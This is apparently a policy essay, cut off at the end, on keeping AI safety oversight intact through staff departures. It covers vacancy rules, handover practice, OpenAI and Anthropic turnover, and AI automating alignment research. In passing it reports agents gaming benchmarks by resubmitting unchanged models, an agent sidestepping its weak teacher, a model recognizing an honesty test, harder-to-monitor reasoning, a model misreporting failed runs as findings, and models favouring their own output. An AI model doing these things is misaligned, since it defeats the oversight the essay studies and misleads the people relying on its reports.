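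Speed is another argument for integration. If a company releases a model every few months, a separate team that receives the finished product may have only days to test it, and by then many people have plans that depend on the launch. A tester who sees the model partway through training can ask for a change while it's still easy to make.

The July merger put safety staff near researchers, but it also put both groups under one vice president, Mia Glaese, to whom Jain reports. When a safety finding threatens a research deadline, Glaese can now settle the disagreement without anyone above her hearing about it. She was already head of alignment and may well side with safety, but her successor might not, which makes the arrangement a key-person risk of its own. Critics quoted by TNW also say that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product.

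A separate team is also easier to hold responsible. Regulators, reporters and the company's own staff can ask a named team what it found, and they can notice if the company closes it. If six testers work in six different research groups, the company can move them to product work one at a time, and reporters will have no team closure to cover.

A separate team is easier to eliminate in one decision, whereas six testers embedded in six groups are unlikely to all lose their jobs in the same reorganization. Embedding testers also lets more people learn the work, because researchers see how their tester does it.

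A small company can get most of the benefits of both by separating the testing from the decision. The testers would work inside the research groups, where they can see problems early. One named person outside research would receive all their findings and have the power to delay a release, and a named deputy would take over if that person is away or leaves. The late-May warning is a reason to send all the findings to one person. A team saw the agents' messages then, but the leaders who handled the server crash in July did not know about them.

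OpenAI has moved some way in this direction and is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a training run or approve restarting it. When the most serious alerts go off, whoever responds is expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. This power belongs to the person on duty, so it should remain in place however many people resign. But it applies to training and testing. OpenAI has published less about who can stop a launch, which is a separate decision with more money at stake.

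The company's willingness to listen matters at least as much as the organization chart. When Preparedness was first hiring, a commenter on the forum post about it asked whether senior managers would stop AGI research if the team concluded they should. In 2026, OpenAI was willing to pause for weeks, cancel a model and keep its largest planned training run on hold for a time, but as far as outsiders know, it has not faced a recommendation to stop altogether.

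### Exits are easier to see than successions

Anthropic has had a reputation for being steadier than OpenAI, and its estimated turnover is lower, but it loses safety leaders too. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned, and Scandinaro left for OpenAI. Outsiders who looked only at that month might conclude that Anthropic's safety work was in trouble.

Sharma's resignation meant that Anthropic lost one person's skill. The resignation alone doesn't show whether Sharma was the only person who could do some part of the job, whether a deputy had already been doing most of it, or whether the post kept its powers. Anthropic has more safety researchers than a five-person nonprofit, so it is more likely to cover the loss, but its size doesn't guarantee that someone had learned Sharma's part of the work.

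Outsiders also cannot compare Anthropic and OpenAI by counting pauses. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI may have paused because it was more cautious that month or because it had more to fix.

News coverage makes this problem worse. When Heidecke left, Gizmodo listed eight events in the recent history of safety leadership at OpenAI. Seven were departures or closures, and the other was Achiam's change of title. The list left out Heidecke's own appointment in 2024, which had gone smoothly enough that few people had reason to write about it. A reader who saw only the list could conclude that no safety post had ever passed to a successor. Gizmodo acknowledged that it might be missing details and found no direct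 evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety work to release products faster.

Madry and Candela both left the Preparedness post without an announcement, so anyone relying on the company's public statements could have missed two consecutive changes of leader. After an unannounced departure, a capable deputy may have taken over the same day, or the post may have stayed empty for ten months.

After someone leaves a safety post, it is more useful to track the work than the person. An outsider can ask who does the work now, when that person started, and when the work last changed a decision. Jain has held OpenAI's safety systems post since July 2026, and the work changed at least one decision, in September, which she explained publicly. OpenAI has not publicly said even who now does the work of the head of Preparedness.

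## Keeping a post's powers and handling a departure

A safety post can stay empty for months, as OpenAI's head of Preparedness post apparently did, if the company can keep releasing models without filling it. Nuclear power plants and investment funds deal with this problem by stopping the riskiest part of the business when too few of the people responsible for it are available.

### How other fields treat an empty post

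The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets minimum crew sizes in its rule 10 CFR 50.54(m). A plant with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift while the reactor is running, and one of each while it is shut down. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. If somebody falls ill during a shift, a plant typically has two hours to bring the crew back to the minimum.

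The plant's owner must meet the minimum with operators licensed by the Commission. They also have to keep in practice. An operator who works fewer than five 12-hour shifts in a quarter (or seven 8-hour ones) must do 40 hours under supervision before taking a normal shift again. A deputy on a safety team could easily go a year without making a decision, so a similar rule would be useful there too.

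Investors in private funds often protect themselves with a key-person clause, which names the managers they are trusting with their money. If one of those managers leaves or stops giving the fund enough time, the fund can't make new investments, though it can complete deals it has already agreed to and look after the companies it owns. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents such investors, recommends making the suspension permanent unless the investors vote within 180 days to lift it.

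David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic. He wants AI companies to learn from industries like nuclear power. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that AI companies need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

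Robinson thinks OpenAI has instead relied on trial and error, improving its guardrails after something goes wrong. He thinks the failures are getting bigger as the models become more capable. He wrote that he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, and added, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

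OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He said it was also strengthening security, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which supports his point about holding models back. But Robinson had complained about staffing and culture, and better monitoring doesn't help much if the only person who can interpret an alert has just resigned.

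The comparison with nuclear power is limited because plant operators run the same machine for decades and have written procedures for most of its faults, whereas nobody can write a licensing exam about a danger that hasn't been seen yet. Robinson's full program would probably take years. A minimum crew is easier to copy, because a company only needs to list the posts and decide what stops when one is empty.

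### What company frameworks and laws cover

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision on a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can therefore approve a launch without delay while a safety post is empty, but with worse advice.

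Anthropic's 2025 framework gave more power to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to approve major decisions together with the chief executive and was responsible for making sure the work had enough resources. Jared Kaplan took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024, so it has survived at least one change of holder. But Kaplan was also the chief science officer, so one of the people who could hold a model back also had a large part in building it.

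A framework that requires two approvals needs to specify what happens if an approver's post is empty. Otherwise an executive with a launch date to meet will be tempted to assume that one approval is enough.

Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies signed, developers should assign clear responsibility for managing severe risks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code describes a structure in which the executive who monitors those risks is separate from the ones who run research and product development. OpenAI's head of safety now reports to a vice president who also runs research, which fits that structure badly, although the company may have given the monitoring duty to someone else.

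California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, may be the most useful of these texts for protecting a post. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance used to implement it, and comply with it. Developers largely choose their own governance, but if one writes a vacancy rule into its framework, breaking that rule can also violate state law. The developer can later weaken the rule, but it must publish the change and explain it within 30 days.

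Companies revise these documents often. Anyone judging a safety team should therefore put a few questions to the version in force that day:

- Which post decides on a release?
- Who decides if that post is empty, and did the company choose that person beforehand?
- What can the company not do during a vacancy?
- Which staff, computing power and access does the post keep when its holder leaves?

### A model vacancy rule

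Here is a rule that a company could add to its framework. The numbers are judgement calls.

1. The board appoints a release safety officer, who can delay any release and any wider use of a new model inside the company. It also appoints a deputy who has already made release decisions under supervision.
2. When the officer leaves or can't be reached for 24 hours, the deputy has all the officer's powers automatically.
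3. The deputy can fill a vacancy for up to 90 days, and the board must appoint a new officer within that time.
4. If the 90 days run out, or if both people have gone, the company can't release any new model that its framework says needs special safeguards. Nor can it give more staff or AI agents access to such a model. Existing products stay available, and the company can still fix their security flaws.
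5. The safety team keeps at least the staff, computing power and access it had on the day the officer left, until the new officer has been in the post for 90 days.
6. The company announces the vacancy within a week of its start, and the new appointment within a week of making it.

The fourth clause covers internal use because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The fifth clause is there because executives kept refusing the Superalignment team's requests for computing power after Sutskever stopped working.

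If this rule had covered OpenAI's head of Preparedness, a post that fell vacant in spring 2025, the 90 days would have run out around July. OpenAI would then have had to fill the post before releasing GPT-5 in August, a model it treated as highly capable in biology and gave special safeguards. Given how much the launch was worth, the company probably would have done so instead of leaving the post empty until the following February.

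### Can one person block a launch by resigning?

Under this rule, an officer who opposes a launch would gain little by resigning to stop it, because she can already delay it and keep her job. If the chief executive or the board has overruled her and she resigns in protest, the deputy takes over the same day and can let the launch go ahead.

The launch stops only if the deputy leaves as well, or if the board is slow. At OpenAI's estimated turnover of 18% a year, the chance that a deputy happens to leave within any 90 days is about 5%. The chance that the officer leaves in a given year and the deputy then follows within 90 days, for unrelated reasons, is therefore:

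0.18 × 0.05 = 0.9%

The two could also resign together to stop the launch, and it would stop until the board appointed a qualified officer. That delay seems acceptable, because if both of the people who know most about a model's risks would rather lose their jobs than approve it, the board ought to spend a few weeks finding out why.

A stricter rule could freeze releases from the first day of any vacancy, as a key-person clause freezes new investments. That would be simpler to enforce, but a single resignation would stop a launch, and a rival could stop one by hiring the officer. A trained deputy who stays in practice makes the milder rule safer.

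### Can the company appoint someone compliant?

This objection is harder to answer. A company that has lost a stubborn officer can appoint an agreeable one within a week and still comply with every clause. The time limit may make this more likely, since a hurried board may settle for whoever is available. Training someone to judge safety research takes about 14 months by the estimate given earlier, so a board that starts looking for candidates after the resignation has started too late.

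The nuclear and investment rules avoid much of this problem because the business doesn't make the final decision on the replacement. The Commission licenses the operators, and the investors vote on whether the fund can start investing again. AI safety staff seem to have no comparable license, so a company's board is usually the nearest substitute. A board can be a poor substitute, especially after it loses its most safety-minded directors, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

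Some additions would make a bad appointment harder to hide. The board could require candidates to judge 50 old reports with known outcomes, some of them flawed, and have an outside organization score the answers. It could also require the new officer to reply in writing to each concern her predecessor left open. She could still dismiss them all, but she would have to sign her reasons, and a reviewer could check them after the next incident. The board could also agree to publish its reasons if it ever removes an officer.

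None of this guarantees independence. An officer who has passed every test may still give in when a launch worth billions of dollars depends on her decision. The rule mainly prevents neglect, where a post stays empty even though nobody decided to end the oversight function. If a company sets out to weaken its own oversight, the rule provides delay and a written record, but only somebody outside the company can do much more.

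### An orderly departure

Suppose D, the person everyone consults about odd results in the invented team of five, resigns with eight weeks' notice. At five reports a week, D and a successor could both judge 40 reports before D leaves, well short of the 100 in the training plan. With two weeks' notice, common in the United States, they would judge only ten. Either period is too short to teach judgement from scratch, so D should spend it on what nobody else can do.

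In the first week, the manager redoes the coverage table without D and tells the team which functions now have no holder. If the gaps are serious, she should also ask D to stay longer. A bonus for another month would cost little compared with an 18-month gap. If D is leaving because of exhaustion, though, a month of part-time work would probably produce a better handover than a month at full time.

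From the second week, the successor does the job and D watches. The successor finds out what she doesn't know only when she has to act, and D needs to be there when that happens. People often do this the other way round, with the expert working until the last afternoon while the successor takes notes. D also introduces the successor to the people the work depends on, such as the engineer who grants access to new models and the contacts at outside testing organizations.

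D's unfinished worries need separate treatment. A decision log records what the team has decided, while a list of open concerns records what it hasn't. The entries might look like this:

| Open concern | Evidence so far | What would settle it | New owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter may be producing the refusals in the virus test | 40 identical refusals, faster than the model's normal answers | Rerun the test with the filter off | D's successor | Week 6 |
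| The model may recognize the honesty test | It mentioned being tested in 3 of 200 transcripts | Rewrite the test to look like ordinary use and compare the scores | C | Week 8 |

A named person has to accept each concern as its new owner. When a concern is left to "the team", usually nobody looks into it. If an executive decides not to pursue a concern, the list should record the executive's name and reason.

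Shortly before D leaves, a board member interviews D, without D's manager present, to learn about the conditions of the work. Separate interviews to draw out D's expertise should have happened long before. The board member might ask which refusal of a request for staff, access or computing power D most regrets, whether anyone pressed D to soften a finding, and which concern D would raise if limited to one. D should see the notes and correct them.

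People who resign sometimes exaggerate, and they may want to continue a quarrel. The board member can allow for that by asking someone who is staying the same questions. If both mention the same refused request, it's probably a real problem.

The company can also pay D for an hour every two weeks over the next six months to answer the successor's questions. This works best if D goes to a nonprofit or a university. It becomes awkward if D joins a competitor, which is a real possibility in California, where the law voids most noncompete agreements. The list of open concerns needs to be good because, in that case, D might be able to discuss only the items on it, and only with a lawyer's approval.

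### Exit agreements and sudden dismissals

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public that month, OpenAI said it would not take away anyone's vested equity and would release former employees from the agreements.

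Such an agreement makes it risky for a former employee to say publicly that a test is bad or that the company ignored a warning, though they can still explain the test to a successor. They may not know whether a frank conversation with a former colleague counts as disparagement. If they stay silent, the people who remain can't learn why they left. A company that wants honest exit interviews should put in writing that nothing an employee says about safety can affect their equity.

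A sudden dismissal does more damage to a handover. In the week of October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

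A normal handover can't happen under those conditions, and the three had a lot to hand over. They describe their jobs in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He had also investigated why the Astra models' written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Balesni had also worked on the breach and on monitoring, and was arranging commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang had co-led the program for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

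OpenAI therefore lost two monitoring researchers at once. If a coverage table had listed Korbak and Balesni as each other's backup, neither could have filled in for the other. OpenAI has plenty of other researchers who work on monitoring, so it may have covered the loss quickly, but it hasn't said who took over.

The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. OpenAI said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to the contact with METR or to the Hugging Face breach.

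Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information to the press and write that they never knowingly went beyond their jobs when dealing with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

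OpenAI has not disclosed what it thinks each of them did, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The letter describes the breach investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time," so OpenAI could have had a clear general policy on sensitive information while its staff were still working out how it applied to an outside investigator who needed to see a great deal. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. That seems sensible whoever is right about October.

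If OpenAI is right, it had a good reason to cut off access immediately, since an employer wouldn't normally let someone suspected of mishandling secrets keep access to them for another eight weeks. The handover then has to be prepared before the dismissal. If a team updates its list of open concerns every month, it loses at most a month of them when someone is dismissed without notice. Having two employees at every important meeting with an outside tester also helps, because it protects the company against a leak and the employee against a false accusation.

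A company can also close a dismissed researcher's accounts but still pay her to answer her successor's questions for a month, with a third person in the room. Many people would refuse, and those who accept may be guarded, but the offer costs little.

The board's role matters more after a dismissal than after a resignation. The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council only after they had lost their jobs, and published the letter on October 8. A rule could require a board member to hear any dismissed safety employee's unresolved concerns within a week. The member wouldn't have to reopen the disciplinary case.

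The greater harm may be to the people who remain. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, and OpenAI disputes their account of events. But even a researcher who doesn't believe them could become more cautious if she is unsure what is allowed. She may then send METR one fewer email or stop volunteering to be the contact, while the coverage table still lists a name for the function.

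California's SB 53 would not clearly protect her. It forbids retaliation against certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on the report, but it does not list outside testing organizations among those recipients.

### Lost to the company or lost to the field

The careers of the three researchers show how much skill moves between organizations. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. OpenAI gained from the training they had received elsewhere, and in October it let all three go, so other employers could hire them.

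What they can do next depends on where they go:

| Destination | What the person can still do | What the person can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Rival company | Test unreleased models and perhaps delay them, if the new post has that power | See or influence the old employer's models |
| Nonprofit | Test models that companies agree to share, train others, publish | Stop a release |
| Regulator | Use whatever legal powers the agency has, and know which questions to ask | See what the law doesn't let the agency demand |

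Someone who can design a test for deception can do it anywhere, once she has learned how the new models behave. Her knowledge of a particular company is harder to reuse. She knows which internal test has stopped working, which logs to read after an alert and which executive will listen at ten in the evening, but most of this stops being useful when she loses her log-in. Confidentiality rules keep her from sharing some of it, and she will forget a lot of the rest within months.

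A move can leave a gap even when all the skill stays in the field. Suppose a company's only transcript reader joins a rival that already has three. If annual turnover is 18% and exits are independent, the rival's chance of losing all its readers within a year falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, which hardly matters. The field has as many transcript readers as before, but her old employer has none.

Outside testers can preserve some of what a departing employee knew. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face breach in late August, and its researchers still know what they learned from Korbak. If OpenAI keeps working with METR, they can tell Korbak's successor a good deal about the investigation. This is one reason to take seriously the dismissed researchers' fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to restrict outside auditors, though OpenAI has given no sign that it intends to. The dismissed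 researchers point out that Sam Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

### Should safety staff leave the frontier companies?

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build the most advanced models in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, 2026. Several people had recently done so. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

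Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He accepted that Anthropic's staff understood the risks, but described them as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. Every company can make that argument about the others, and if they all act on it, the race continues. A safety researcher who stays may strengthen her company's argument, because her presence lets it tell customers and recruits that it is the careful one.

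Robinson gave a more practical reason. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. There were twelve launches in three and a half years, an average of one every three and a half months. He concluded that better incentives for safety had to come largely from outside the company.

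The best argument for staying is that someone has to be inside the company when a model fails a test. OpenAI's researchers found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, and no outsider could have stopped that release. If those researchers had all left in the summer, the company might have found the problems later or launched anyway. Their replacements would have come from the people still willing to work there, who are likely to worry less about safety.

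Employees can sometimes also speak out without leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed some of Coxon's claims while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

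Those statements can be read the other way. If a company keeps building even though its most senior people are the most worried, worry inside the company evidently isn't enough to stop it. Marks himself blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. A safety researcher can do little about either, but she may still prevent a particular bad release, which has value even if the race continues.

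The effect of resignations depends on how many people leave. If nearly all the safety staff at a company resigned together, the company might have to stop, because it could no longer complete the tests its own framework requires. If only a tenth resigned, it would carry on with weaker oversight, probably without the people most willing to object. Someone deciding alone whether to resign should expect something closer to the second outcome.

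Whether to stay also depends on the job. A researcher can ask herself whether anything she found in the past year changed a release, a training run or a test, and whether anyone else could do her work tomorrow. If her findings still change decisions and nobody could replace her, she does more good by staying at least until a successor is ready. If executives have ignored her for a year, she no longer provides oversight, so little is lost if she leaves, and she might be more useful to a regulator or an outside tester. Many people will be in between, and for them it makes sense to train a deputy now, since that helps whether they stay or leave.

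When a safety officer resigns in protest and there is no vacancy rule, her departure removes a check and the launch goes ahead. A vacancy rule would require her company to replace her with a qualified person or hold back its next risky model, so she could resign without removing that check.

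## When a few people oversee research done by AI

A vacancy rule can make a company look for a qualified safety officer, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified people. As AI systems take over more of the research, each person who checks it is responsible for more of it, and the systems are also taking over the junior work that used to train new checkers. However, some of a key person's expertise may end up in an AI system, which would make losing her less serious.

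### How much AI does already

By September 2026 OpenAI had what it calls an automated research intern. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour blocks of an AI agent's running time) for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the humans worked. These figures measure running time, not useful output. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

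In alignment research, AI has made the most progress on problems where results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. 28 experienced safety researchers proposed fixes for seven of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, which kept the best of roughly 150 attempts at each problem, while the humans could not revise their ideas. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

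In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5's repairs closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. That is impressive, though the test covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix. The paper also circulates as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which is the better title because the agents need a benchmark to improve against.

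AI models do much worse when they have to come up with something new. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that recent models tried to match a training technique that humans had just invented and the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains.

### What the companies plan for people

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions with less human supervision, which would mean people giving up part of their role in setting research priorities.

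At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) predicts that the bottleneck could move from having ideas to evaluating them, and calls for humans to inspect the results and the methods. The company's weak-to-strong experiment shows why this inspection is needed. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually right, and told the strong model to give that answer and ignore its weak teacher.

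Bowkis and colleagues expect the human role to shrink further, until researchers resemble a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. All these plans depend on a few people's judgement, and none sets a minimum number of people.

### One departure from a team of four

Suppose each of four reviewers checks five research reports a week, and AI then raises that to 50:

| | 5 reports each | 50 reports each |
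|---|---|---|
| Reports the team checks per week | 20 | 200 |
| Time per report in a 40-hour week | 8 hours | 48 minutes |
| Unchecked per week after one departure | 5 | 50 |
| Unchecked over an 18-month gap | 390 | 3,900 |
| Time per report if the other three cover everything | 6 hours | 36 minutes |

One departure removes a quarter of the team's checking in both columns. In the second column, that quarter is 50 reports a week, two and a half times what the whole team used to check. The remaining three could cover for the missing reviewer, but they would have only 36 minutes per report, which is long enough to read it but probably too short to rerun anything.

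The tenfold figure may overstate the harm, since 50 AI-written reports could be 50 small variations on one experiment. Counting the decisions that depend on them makes more sense. But the table may understate the harm, because a company whose reviewers each cover ten times as much will be tempted to employ fewer of them. With two reviewers, one resignation would leave 100 reports a week unchecked.

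Nobody can check 50 reports a week without help, so AI will do much of the checking as well. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. One person spending eight hours on each would need more than six years to check them all. An AI monitor read the records instead and flagged 39 cases of cheating, or 2.4%. Most were attempts to resubmit an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

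Someone still has to find out what the monitor missed. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 100 of the 1,562 unflagged records and finds no cheating. The rest could still contain about 45 missed cases, more than the monitor caught. The person who knows this, and knows which records to read next, is a key person even if the monitor does 99% of the reading. Checking the monitor therefore needs its own row in the coverage table.

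That person also needs access to more than finished papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a review that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers and showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript. AI can help with the deeper checks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes a 12-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories reviewed one another's studies. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

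### Where the next reviewers come from

Research teams used to give juniors well-defined tasks that take a few days. Juniors learn what a broken experiment looks like by doing these tasks, and they need to know that before anyone can train them to judge other people's experiments.

OpenAI shows early signs of this change. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 because coding agents are good at this, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This saves everybody time, but fewer newcomers hear an experienced colleague explain what went wrong. However, OpenAI describes the change as removing a bottleneck and did not measure what anyone learned.

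A team of four with 18% yearly turnover loses someone about every 17 months. If it stops hiring juniors, it will see no problem for the first year or two, because its experienced people are still there and agents are doing the junior work more cheaply. It will notice the problem when it needs to start someone on the 14-month training and has nobody ready.

AI could also help train junior researchers faster. An agent could write a hundred practice reports with planted flaws in an afternoon, and a junior who directs agents could see the results of more experiments in a month than her predecessor saw in a year. How much she learns probably depends on whether she has to predict and explain those results or only passes them on.

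### Do people learn less when AI helps?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized experiment in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI probably got better at this because they had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

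How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
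| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so stronger learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the bottom row is worrying for a safety team. The four people in it learned the least, and they repeatedly asked an AI whether something was correct, which is close to what a lazy reviewer would do.

The experiment differs greatly from alignment work. It lasted about an hour, the library had a manual, and every quiz question had a right answer. A successor spends a year or more learning to judge questions whose right answers may never be known. The result is good evidence that she could fail to learn basic skills such as debugging, but it is little evidence about whether her judgement would suffer.

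Other studies also link AI use to weaker skill development, with an important exception. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use while practicing tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those on the rosters of two elite contests. One explanation is that contests that forbid AI select for people who used it to learn rather than to avoid learning. A manager can apply a similar test by having the successor judge ten reports without AI every few months.

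*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials of AI help and finds that it often raises people's performance while they use it but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower. According to the paper, though, nobody has yet proved that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Can an AI system hold D's expertise?

The best-known evidence that AI can pass on skill comes from call centers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that a conversational AI assistant spread the practices of skilled support workers to novices. According to Shen and Tamkin, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues on average, and the least experienced people tend to gain the most in studies of this kind.

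If a similar assistant worked for a safety team, losing D, the person everyone in the invented team consults about odd results, would do less damage. But support workers answer much the same questions all day and soon learn from customers whether their answers worked, which leaves a large record of what good workers do and whether it succeeds. D judges five reports a week and may never learn the truth about some of them. An assistant could probably learn D's routine checks, such as looking for identical refusals, but the call-center result gives little reason to expect it to learn D's suspicion of something new.

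*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) offers a closer comparison. In it, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers, and leading AI models agreed only weakly with their ratings. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of scientist, or letting it look up relevant documents, barely improved the agreement. So a team that gives a chatbot D's old memos and asks it to think like D should not expect its judgments to be much closer to D's.

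Training a model on the scientists' ratings worked better. A fairly small model trained this way beat the leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. This is the most encouraging result for storing judgement. However, the study collected 25,139 sets of ratings, which would take D about a hundred years at five reports a week. A useful model of D might need far fewer, but nobody seems to have tried. The scientists were also rating how novel, feasible and likely to be true an idea was, and a model that matches their ratings will also reproduce their mistakes.

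Tests of AI on real research work suggest that it lacks the skill D is valued for. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an early round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which is the kind of mistake D would be there to catch.

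The next round came out in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any of these tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

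That last weakness is serious in a reviewer, since a stand-in for D would often be judging reports written by a copy of itself. Better models may not fix it. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, covered in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse.

Epoch's work is not safety work, and the models' scores are rising fast. In October the best models, including Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in under a month. A manager should be wary of any plan that assumes AI will still be bad at this work in two years.

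Even a good stand-in would add a new common-cause risk. Suppose three human reviewers each miss 40% of flaws, independently. Together they would miss only 6.4% of flaws, whereas three copies of one model might all miss the same 40%. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this on a larger scale, because a safety assessment could combine hundreds of AI-produced results that look like separate evidence but share one mistake. A stand-in would also have only D's skill, not any authority D had.

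### The circularity problem

There is a more basic objection to replacing D with an AI system after D has left:

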